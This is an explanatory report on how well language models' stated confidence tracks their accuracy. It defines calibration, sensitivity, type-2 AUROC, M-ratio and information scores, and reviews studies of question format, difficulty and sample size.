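# How well language models' confidence tracks their accuracy across question difficulty and answer format

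## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

A language model can attach a confidence rating to each answer, such as "Lake Biwa, 95%". Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a user has time to check only 200 of the answers. If the ratings are unrelated to which answers are wrong, the 200 lowest-rated answers will contain about 40 errors, as many as a random 200 would. If every wrong answer is rated lower than every right one, checking the 200 lowest-rated answers will catch every error, even though the model is no more accurate. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) suggests that people could reserve their checking for outputs that a model reports as unreliable.

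Psychologists studied the same link in people long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. Confidence is a number or signal showing how likely the answerer considers its own answer to be right. When a model writes this number on request, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, it is called stated confidence. Researchers can also compute a number from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that one of these measures may match a model's accuracy well while the other matches it badly. A finding based on one measure therefore may not apply to the other.

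### Calibration and sensitivity

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfidence is the amount by which it falls short. A model can have zero overconfidence and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 10% to the other half, and gets half of each group right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 50%, but its confidence is off by 40 percentage points in each group.

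Metacognitive sensitivity (sensitivity for short) is how well confidence separates an answerer's right answers from its wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated without being sensitive. If it attaches 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its identical ratings can't help the user with 200 lookups choose which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which particular answers are errors.

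Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, in which an answerer gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Sensitivity is perfect, because anyone who has noticed the pattern can pick out every error, but a user who takes "99%" at face value will trust answers that are always wrong. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a standard guide to these measures in psychology, gives a milder example. Its imagined subject is right 60% of the time, and she rates each right answer at 90% and each wrong one at 80%. Her mean confidence is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points.

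Computer scientists would more often report her expected calibration error. They group answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Her confidence is 10 points too low in the 90% bin and 80 points too high in the 80% bin, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 38 points. This is larger than her overconfidence, where the two gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel. Neither number measures how well her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, which they do perfectly.

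Terminology varies between papers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ordering of answers by confidence, which this report calls sensitivity. Other authors call it "discrimination" or "resolution".

Calibration and sensitivity both matter to a user, but Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration often improves with a correction applied after the fact, while sensitivity typically requires changes to the model or its training. If a model's answers at "95%" confidence are right 80% of the time, one can relabel 95 as 80. This changes the confidence levels but keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't improve sensitivity, which depends on that order.

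Training can also improve a model's calibration without improving its sensitivity. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, with a reward for right answers minus a penalty equal to the squared gap between stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Calibration error fell, but sensitivity did not improve. A model that gives every answer the same confidence *c*, and is right with frequency *p*, gets an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². It can remove the second term by moving *c* to *p*, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found something close to this. Before the training, fewer than 5% of the model's ratings were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning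 can reward only the ratings a model produces, so the training mostly changed how often the model used each of a few high ratings. When they first fine-tuned the model on examples spread over the whole scale, the later training improved both calibration and sensitivity. So a reward for calibration alone may not be enough to improve sensitivity.

### Type-2 AUROC

The usual measure of sensitivity is the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. "Type 2" marks a judgement about one's own answer, as opposed to the "type 1" judgement about the world that the answer itself expresses. As a formula,

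AUROC is the fraction of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence, with each tie counted as half a pair.

Take a model that has answered five questions:

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | right |
| B | 80 | right |
| C | 70 | right |
| D | 80 | wrong |
| E | 55 | wrong |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. Against D, answer A wins (1 point), B ties (½) and C loses (0). Against E, all three right answers win (3 points). The total is 4½ out of 6, so the AUROC is 0.75.

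Mean confidence in the table is 76% and accuracy is 60%, so overconfidence is 16 points. Subtracting 16 from every rating removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order of the answers doesn't change. Replacing every rating with 60 gives perfect calibration but lowers the AUROC to 0.5, because all six pairs of correct and incorrect answers are then tied.

The name comes from a second way to calculate the same number, which Fleming and Lau describe. This method takes each confidence level in turn as the cut-off for "high confidence" and plots the share of right answers at or above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers at or above it. With a cut-off of 95, a third of the right answers and none of the wrong ones qualify. At 80, two thirds of the right answers and half of the wrong ones qualify. At 70, all of the right answers and half of the wrong ones do,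 and at 55 every answer does. If straight lines join these points, starting from the corner where nothing qualifies, the area under them is 0.75.

An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence. To illustrate the values in between, Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds its least confident answers to bring errors down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model also has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 it withholds about 28% of them, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above. The published values they collected for realistic factual questions mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85, though several came from models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-4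 and GPT-4o-mini.

Li and Steyvers tested whether such differences matter to people who take advice. They showed 110 participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was the most frequent. Each participant answered, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise. The experimenters set the assistant's accuracy and AUROC in advance. With the assistant's accuracy fixed at 66%, participants' final accuracy rose with its AUROC, from 67% at 0.50 to 69% at 0.76, 73% at 0.89 and 78% at 0.99. A fifth group also reached 78% with an assistant that had an AUROC of 0.99 but was right only 55% of the time. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial, so they could judge how informative the confidence ratings were. Chatbot users often don't get this feedback.

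AUROC can be especially misleading for language models because many of them give nearly the same high confidence to every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of small models whose weights anyone can download, found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 that depended on the 3–13% of replies rated below the top of the scale. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and that it gives a lower rating to one in ten of those and the top rating to all its other answers. The AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. This suggests that all the ratings are nearly worthless, but every low rating correctly marks a wrong answer, and only the top rating fails to help the user separate right answers from wrong ones.

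AUROC also tends to rise with skill at the task, so psychologists use it alongside efficiency measures such as the M-ratio (the observed sensitivity divided by d', the skill at a two-choice task) and a normalised information score. Results for systems that decline to answer when unsure also mix task skill with the ability to detect errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separated the two abilities and found that models trained to abstain outperformed models that merely withhold low-confidence answers mainly by answering better, not by identifying their errors better.

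### One question in three formats

The form of a question also affects what a rating can mean. A question about the largest lake in Japan, which Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, put to people and to GPT-4, comes in three versions:

- Two-choice: is Lake Biwa the largest lake in Japan by area, yes or no?
- Four-choice: which of these lakes has the largest area, Biwa, Saroma, Kasumigaura or Nakaumi?
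- Open: what is the largest lake in Japan?

Someone who knows nothing about Japanese lakes will be right half the time on a two-choice question about them, a quarter of the time on a four-choice question, and practically never on an open question, which has to be answered in one's own words without options. Calibrated confidence in a blind guess is therefore 50%, 25% or close to zero, depending on the format. A user who reads "50%" needs to know the format, because that rating indicates pure guessing on a two-choice question but real, if shaky, knowledge on an open one.

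Guessing also affects sensitivity. Lucky and unlucky guesses should get the same confidence rating, because nothing distinguishes them when the answer is given. A test with many lucky guesses therefore contains right answers that no honest rating could separate from the wrong ones. Open questions largely avoid this problem, but someone has to decide which free-form answers count as correct.

### Three meanings of "stable"

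A model's confidence can be stable in several senses. Its sensitivity can stay the same under different conditions, for instance on easy and hard questions. The ranking of individuals can stay the same across tasks, so whoever best separates right from wrong answers on one test also does so on the next. The result can also stay the same when someone repeats the test.

A model's sensitivity and its rank among other models can change independently. Suppose three models have AUROCs of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 on easy questions and 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 on hard ones. Their ranking is the same on both sets, but every model has lost sensitivity. A model that scores 0.72 on both sets has kept its sensitivity, even if its rank changes because other models' scores rise above or fall below 0.72.

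Real models show similar splits. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models in March and April 2026, on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.71, but its sensitivity depended on the subject, with an AUROC of 0.89 on applied and professional subjects and 0.49 on natural science.

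Across all the models, by contrast, overall AUROCs on one random half of the questions correlated at 0.87 with those on the other half, which is a rough substitute for repeating the test. But 20 of the models had also taken a separate test, where they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and their AUROCs on the two tests had a rank correlation of zero. The tests differed in both their questions and their way of obtaining confidence, so the comparison cannot show which difference changed the ranking.

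When Cacioli reran the model GLM-5 three months later, 98.5% of the 598 shared answers kept their status as right or wrong, but confidence in individual answers correlated at only 0.71 between the runs. Confidence varied even though the setting Cacioli used makes a model always choose its most probable next word, which might seem to ensure it passes the repetition test.

In psychology, a trait is a tendency that distinguishes one individual from another and persists across tasks and occasions. Showing that a model has a trait of confidence therefore requires repeatable results and a stable ranking of models. The model's sensitivity can still vary with question difficulty, as long as its rank stays the same.

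## Measuring self-monitoring apart from skill at the task

Someone who finds a test easy will usually have a higher type-2 AUROC on it than someone who finds it hard, even if both make the best possible use of what they know. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, attributes this to guessing, because a harder test forces more guesses and no confidence rating can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. So a model with a higher AUROC than another may be better at recognising its errors, or just better at the task. The M-ratio, the best-known attempt to separate these abilities, comes from a simple model of how people choose between two options.

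### The two-choice model

The model belongs to signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. Suppose someone reads a series of sentences, half positive and half negative, and has to classify each one.

1. Each sentence gives the reader an amount of evidence, *x*. For positive sentences, *x* varies around +d'/2, and for negative ones around −d'/2. In both cases it follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d' (d-prime), the reader's skill at the task.
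2. The reader answers "positive" if *x* is above a cut-off and "negative" if it is below. With the cut-off at zero, the chance of a right answer is Φ(d'/2), where Φ(*a*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *a*.
3. The reader then rates confidence. The further *x* lies from zero, the more likely the answer is to be right. For an ideal observer, who bases the rating on exactly the same evidence as the answer and loses none of it, the chance of being right is 1/(1 + e^(−d'|*x*|)).

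Nobody can observe *x* directly, but researchers can calculate d' from the answers:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of positive sentences that the reader calls positive, F is the share of negative sentences that the reader calls positive, and z is the inverse of Φ. If H is 69% and F is 31%, then d' is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A reader who is more inclined to say "positive" has a higher H and a higher F, but the same d' in this model.

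An ideal observer with a d' of 1 gets 69% of the sentences right, and one with a d' of 2 gets 84% right. The best possible confidence is below 60% for 28% of the sentences for the first observer, but for only 10% for the second. As a result, the first has a type-2 AUROC of about 0.66 and the second about 0.80. Both use all the information they have, so the whole gap of 0.14 comes from skill at the task. An AUROC of 0.75 would be above the ideal for an observer who gets 69% right but below it for one who gets 84% right.

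### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Meta-d' measures sensitivity in the same units as skill. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. To estimate it, researchers count how often right and wrong answers received each rating, then find the ideal observer whose ratings would best fit those counts. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d'.

Both ideal observers above have an M-ratio of 1. Suppose a third person also gets 84% right, but their ratings separate right from wrong answers only as well as those of the ideal observer with a d' of 1. Their meta-d' is then 1 and their d' is 2, so their M-ratio is 0.5.

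*Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, gives the usual interpretation of the M-ratio. A ratio below 1 means that the ratings contain less information than the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio above 1 means that they draw on something more, as could happen when someone notices a slip just after answering. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns against assuming either interpretation, partly because a mixture of easy and hard questions can raise the M-ratio. An answerer who gives high ratings to all the easy questions and low ratings to all the hard ones will separate many right answers from wrong ones without judging any individual answer well. Most tests of language models contain such a mixture.

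The M-ratio also relies on the assumption that the evidence follows normal curves. Knowledge questions can violate this assumption, because people often either know the answer or have to guess. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, describe an imaginary participant who gets 70% of 400 two-choice questions right. The participant is right on 91% of the 176 confident answers and 54% of the 224 unsure ones, which gives an M-ratio of 1.8. Evidence that is strong for some questions and almost absent for others, with little in between, is enough to produce this figure without any extra insight.

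Open questions cause a more basic problem, because calculating d' requires two kinds of question and two possible responses, and "What is the largest lake in Japan?" provides neither. One workaround is to treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds. According to Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), this fails because d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of ratings and outcomes, so the M-ratio is close to 1 however well the language model monitors itself. Cacioli reported M-ratios for open questions in an earlier version of the study but later replaced them. Servajean and Servajean also warn that the workaround may break the assumptions behind meta-d', although they consider it usable in practice. Four-choice questions don't fit the signal detection model either, and Rahnev notes that most measures of metacognition apply only to two-choice tasks.

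### An information score for other formats

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measures that need only the confidence rating of each answer and whether it was right. One of them, the normalised information score, is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the ratings remove. It also works for open questions.

The unit of uncertainty is the bit. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the uncertainty about a randomly chosen answer (its entropy) is

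h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when half the answers are right, and 0 when all or none of them are. The score compares the uncertainty before and after someone looks at the rating:

normalised information score = [H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)] / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy for all the answers together. H(correct | confidence) is the average of the entropies at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers at that level. The score is called meta-I2r in papers.

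Dayan calculates the information for a participant who judged which way a briefly shown pattern was tilted. The participant was right on 855 of 998 trials, so the initial uncertainty is 0.593 bits. Dayan divided the ratings into high and low:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 420 | 415 | 0.093 bits |
| Low | 578 | 440 | 0.793 bits |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.498 bits. The ratings therefore remove about 0.094 bits, which is 16% of the initial uncertainty, so the score is 0.16.

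The score does not reflect the direction of the ratings, so a model that gave high confidence to its errors and low confidence to its right answers would score as well as one that did the opposite. The AUROC is therefore worth reporting too, because it would be below 0.5 for the first model.

The score also depends on skill, even after the division by H(correct). An ideal observer scores about 0.06 with a d' of 1 and about 0.19 with a d' of 2, although the M-ratio is 1 in both cases. Meyen and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in simulations. They suggest dividing the information in the ratings by the difference between the most and the least information that an answerer with the same accuracy could provide. On this scale, 0 means every answer gets the same confidence, and on two-choice questions 1 means every answer is either a certainty or a pure guess. Their imaginary participant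 with an M-ratio of 1.8 scores 0.50.

In small samples, chance inflates the normalised information score. Suppose a model gives 20 answers and a different rating to each. Each rating then belongs to only one answer, so knowing the rating removes all uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and the score is 1. This happens even if the model chose its ratings at random. The inflation shrinks as the number of answers per rating grows, but slowly. If a model gets 80% of 200 questions right and spreads its answers evenly over ten ratings at random, its score will be about 0.05 on average.

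To correct for this, researchers randomly shuffle the same ratings among the answers, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times (2,000 in Cacioli's study of open questions). They average the shuffled scores to estimate what chance alone would produce, then subtract that average from the original score. In the example with 20 answers, every shuffle also gives a score of 1, so the corrected score is 0. Meyen and colleagues point out that corrections can reduce the bias but can't remove it.

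### How the measures perform on human data

Rahnev compared 17 measures on six existing data sets in which people made two-choice judgements about images and rated their confidence. The first test was whether each measure falls when the ratings get worse. In a small share of the trials, Rahnev lowered the confidence by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. With 400 trials, altering 2% of the ratings lowered the measures by an average of about one standard deviation of their usual fluctuation. With 50 trials, the drop was only about a third of a standard deviation, so a real difference of this size would be hard to notice.

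Rahnev then compared each measure between harder and easier versions of the same task. In a separate test, Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more or less confident overall. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d), averaged over three data sets for each test. An ideal measure would be zero in both columns.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence |
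|---|---|---|
| Type-2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |

AUROC rose very strongly as the task got easier, as the two-choice model predicts. Dividing by d' removed most of this effect, while subtracting d' overcorrected. The M-ratio still fell slightly on easier tasks and rose with overall confidence, but Rahnev recommends it as the default because none of the other 16 measures was clearly better.

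Guggenmos reached a similar conclusion from the Confidence Database, a much larger and more varied collection with 6,912 participants. On average, the M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each additional unit of d'. This error is small when comparing people with d' values of 1 and 2, but it could matter in a very large study, which can detect a difference of this size.

A bigger problem with the M-ratio is noise. Guggenmos found that even among people with at least 400 trials and reasonable skill, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the shares were 4% and 10%. Small values of d' make the noise worse, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error in meta-d'.

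Guggenmos tested how repeatable the M-ratio is by splitting each person's trials into two halves and correlating the results across people. The correlation was 0.6 or lower with fewer than 400 trials in each half, about 0.7 with 400–600, and 0.85 with 600–800. Guggenmos therefore recommends at least 400 trials. In simulations with 400–600 trials, the correlation also rose with skill, from about 0.4 at 60% accuracy to about 0.8 at 80%.

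Rahnev found much higher agreement between halves, above 0.83 for every measure with 100 trials. Rahnev suggests this is because many of the studies in Guggenmos's analysis mixed several conditions, while Rahnev analysed one condition at a time. With only 50 trials, though, agreement was low in Rahnev's data too, averaging 0.42.

Two halves of the same session can agree even if a person's results change from day to day. Guggenmos calls the split-half figures "test-retest reliability", but Rahnev reserves the term for comparisons between days. Only one of Rahnev's data sets allowed such a comparison, in which 70 people did 500 trials on each of six days. The reliability of the M-ratio across days was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. The reliability of d' was 0.84 with 400 trials, and that of average confidence was above 0.86 even with 50.

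AUROC and the other measures that don't correct for skill were more repeatable than the M-ratio. This may not be an advantage, because they partly measure skill, which is stable. A person who is good at the task every day will tend to have a high AUROC every day, even if their self-monitoring varies. The M-ratio's low reliability weakens any correlation between it and a person's other characteristics.

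### Three language models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied the M-ratio to three models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all of which newer systems have since overtaken. GPT-5 ran at its default "medium" reasoning effort, and DeepSeek ran without extended reasoning. The models did three two-choice tasks:

- Sentiment: is this sentence or fragment positive or negative?
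- Source: does this sentence come from speech or from writing?
- Missing word: has someone removed a "the" from this sentence?

The model saw each sentence in a new conversation and gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The experimenters used 10,000 sentences for each task except sentiment, which needed 20,000 because the models were so good at it. Their d' on that task was above 3, which for an unbiased observer means about 93% or more of answers are right.

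| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Source | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Source | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
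| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1 but well above zero, so by this measure the models' ratings captured much, but not all, of the information behind their answers. The true efficiency may be somewhat lower, because the sentences probably varied in difficulty, which can raise the M-ratio.

AUROC and the M-ratio differ most in comparisons of the same model on different tasks. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.87 on sentiment and 0.73 on source, but its M-ratio was almost the same on both. Its d' was much higher on sentiment, so the gap in AUROC seems to reflect skill at the task rather than better self-monitoring. DeepSeek's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, while its M-ratio stayed between 0.65 and 0.71. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 on sentiment to 0.77 on source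 and 0.69 on missing words. Its efficiency seems to have depended on the task, so a single M-ratio would not describe it well.

On the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly ranked the models the same way, partly because the models' d' values were often similar. The missing-word task was the exception, because GPT-5's d' was more than twice that of the others. Its AUROC of 0.77 looks far better than DeepSeek's 0.57 and Mistral's 0.55, but its lead in M-ratio was much smaller, and Servajean and Servajean could not rule out that the true difference was too small to matter in practice.

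In one comparison, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the sentiment task than Mistral had on the source task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean attribute the reversal to DeepSeek's higher d' on its task.

Skill is probably not the only reason. Outside the sentiment task, Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence ratings, which creates many ties and brings the AUROC closer to 0.5. Meta-d' is much less sensitive to ties because it can be fitted as if the ideal observer also used only two ratings. On the source task, Mistral's meta-d' was 1.77. An ideal observer with a d' of 1.77 and a finely graded scale would have an AUROC of about 0.77, but Mistral's was 0.67.

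The AUROC is more informative for someone who wants to know which of Mistral's answers to check, because they can't use confidence to separate answers with the same rating, even if the M-ratio makes the model look efficient. The M-ratio is more useful for comparing how well two models monitor themselves when they differ in skill.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models would account for risk in the answers themselves. They told a model that one of the two answers would be especially risky and measured how far the cut-off between the answers moved. The cut-off is *c* = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is zero for an answerer with no preference. On the source task, GPT-5's cut-off was −0.13 without a warning. With a warning, it moved to −1.21 or +1.00, depending on which answer was risky, and both shifts favored the less risky answer.

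DeepSeek and Mistral usually moved in the right direction too, though often by less. In 23 of 27 comparisons between risk conditions, d' didn't clearly change. If the models had switched answers at random to avoid the risky one, d' would have fallen. They more likely switched mainly on sentences where the evidence was weak, which suggests that they can use their uncertainty even when nobody asks for a rating.

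### How few errors blur the estimate

All these measures compare right answers with wrong ones, so they need enough of both. If a model makes no errors, its AUROC is undefined. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a 2026 study of people who used AI assistants, used a short test. In one group, 64 of 144 participants got every item right or every item wrong, so the researchers had to exclude them from the analysis of sensitivity.

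When a model makes only a handful of errors, AUROC can be computed but is imprecise. For each wrong answer, it in effect takes the share of right answers to which the model gave higher confidence than that answer, then averages these shares. With five wrong answers, it averages only five numbers, no matter how many right answers there are.

When the AUROC is near 0.75, a standard approximation gives these shares a standard deviation of about 0.19. Dividing by the square root of the number of errors gives 0.04 for 20 errors and 0.09 for five. The right answers add a little more uncertainty. On a test of 250 questions, the results are:

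| Accuracy | Errors | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 20 | 0.05 | 0.66–0.84 |
| 98% | 5 | 0.09 | 0.58–0.92 |

With five errors, a measured AUROC of 0.75 could come from ratings that are nearly worthless or from ratings that are excellent. If two models each make five errors on separate sets of questions, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between their AUROCs only if that difference is at least about 0.25.

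Strong models now make very few errors on many older tests, so estimating their AUROC precisely with the same kind of question takes a much larger sample. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 700 questions for a model that gets 80% right and about 5,000 for one that gets 98% right. Servajean and Servajean used large samples, which made their estimates much more precise. On the sentiment task, GPT-5 made roughly a thousand errors, and the 95% interval for its AUROC was 0.866 to 0.882.

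High accuracy also makes the M-ratio less stable, because z changes quickly near 0% and 100%. On a test with 100 positive items, one more correct answer can raise H from 98% to 99%, which raises z(H) from 2.05 to 2.33. Rahnev excluded people who got more than 95% right, partly because their scores can be unstable, so the human evidence in favour of the M-ratio doesn't cover the accuracy that strong models reach on easy tests. Harder questions would produce more errors from the same number of answers, but they would also lower d', which would lower the AUROC that even an ideal observer could achieve.

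## How difficulty affects confidence and the detection of errors

Harder questions give researchers more errors to analyse, but difficulty also changes the model's confidence ratings. A model may be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, and a test that mixes the two can make the model seem better at detecting its errors than it is. Researchers studying these effects define difficulty in at least three ways.

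### Three meanings of difficulty

Population difficulty is the share of some group of answerers who get a question wrong. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculated it from the error rates of eight open language models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems. Half of the problems came from HARP and half from E2H-AMC, two collections with human difficulty labels. The models' error rates had a rank correlation with these labels of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC, so problems that are hard for models are only somewhat more likely to be hard for people. Difficulty rankings also depend on which models are used. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP.

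A model's own failure rate on a question is how often it gets that question wrong over many attempts. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a related measure, the share of right answers in 20 runs of GPT-4o. A model's own failure rate can differ greatly from population difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Four models solved 95–97% of the puzzles, and the other seven solved 29–45%.

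Apparent difficulty is how hard a question looks before anyone has solved it. Researchers measure it by asking a model to rate the question, say from 1 to 10, without answering it. A question can look routine but contain a trap that most answerers miss.

A model's confidence in its answer to a question should match how often it answers that question correctly. If it gets the question wrong in 30% of its attempts, its confidence ratings for that question should average about 70%. Population difficulty and apparent difficulty are useful to the model only as clues to its own success rate.

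### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. Michael and colleagues looked for it in models from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems have since overtaken all of them. They classed five as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six as chat models. On most of the question sets, a model briefly explained its reasoning, gave an answer and stated how likely that answer was to be right.

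Over all six question sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The averages over the 11 models for each set were:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Four-choice science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Four-choice questions about a passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Five-choice logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
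| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Weighting these averages by the number of questions gives totals of about 81% and 72%, which are lower than the reported totals but have the same 9-point gap.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. But the size of the overconfidence didn't closely track accuracy, and the sets differ in many ways besides difficulty. On HaluEval, "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were true, so it was the same for every model, regardless of how well the model judged those answers.

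The logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because the questions are identical and only the models' failure rates differ. The seven models that failed often averaged 78% confidence and 37% accuracy, while the four that rarely failed averaged 94% confidence and 96% accuracy. One of these four, OpenAI's o3, was underconfident by 15 points.

Other studies found the same pattern. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), all 12 models were more confident relative to their accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones. The GPT model's overconfidence rose from 11 to 37 points, while the Claude model went from 3 points of underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on school, college and expert science questions. GPT-4o's calibration error was 3 points on high-school biology, where it got 95% right,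 and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right.

The hard-easy effect comes partly from the limits of the confidence scale. A model that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 percentage points, and one that is right 10% of the time can't be underconfident by more than 10. Any confidence ratings that don't follow accuracy all the way to these extremes will show some of the effect.

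### Changing the difficulty without changing the task

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and give the probability that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions use 1, 10 or 20 years, and the sex and minimum age vary too.

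There is no single right answer, so the score is a probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. If the model guesses age *k* and the allowed error is *r* years, the score is

*p*(*k*, *r*) = the sum of *S*(*i*) × *q*(*i*) over all ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

Here *S*(*i*) is the chance that someone of that sex who has reached the minimum age lives to age *i*, and *q*(*i*) is the chance that a person who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the score of the best possible guess. A question is very easy if it allows a 20-year margin for a man who has reached 80, and very hard if it allows a 1-year margin for someone of unknown age. Difficulty therefore depends on the tables and not on how the models performed.

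At the 1-year margin, mean confidence was 34.2% but the actual probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin, mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the actual probability, but by 46 percentage points compared with 82.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means overconfidence is the same at every difficulty, while a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, if the model's guesses are close to the best possible. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. So when the best achievable probability fell by 10 points, a typical reasoning model lowered its confidence by about 8 points and a typical chat model by about 3.

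The two kinds of model guessed almost equally well, with average scores of 54% and 53%, but their confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94 on average for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. The groups overlapped somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counted as a chat model, had a slope of 0.19, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.33. Slopes ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80% and hardly depended on difficulty.

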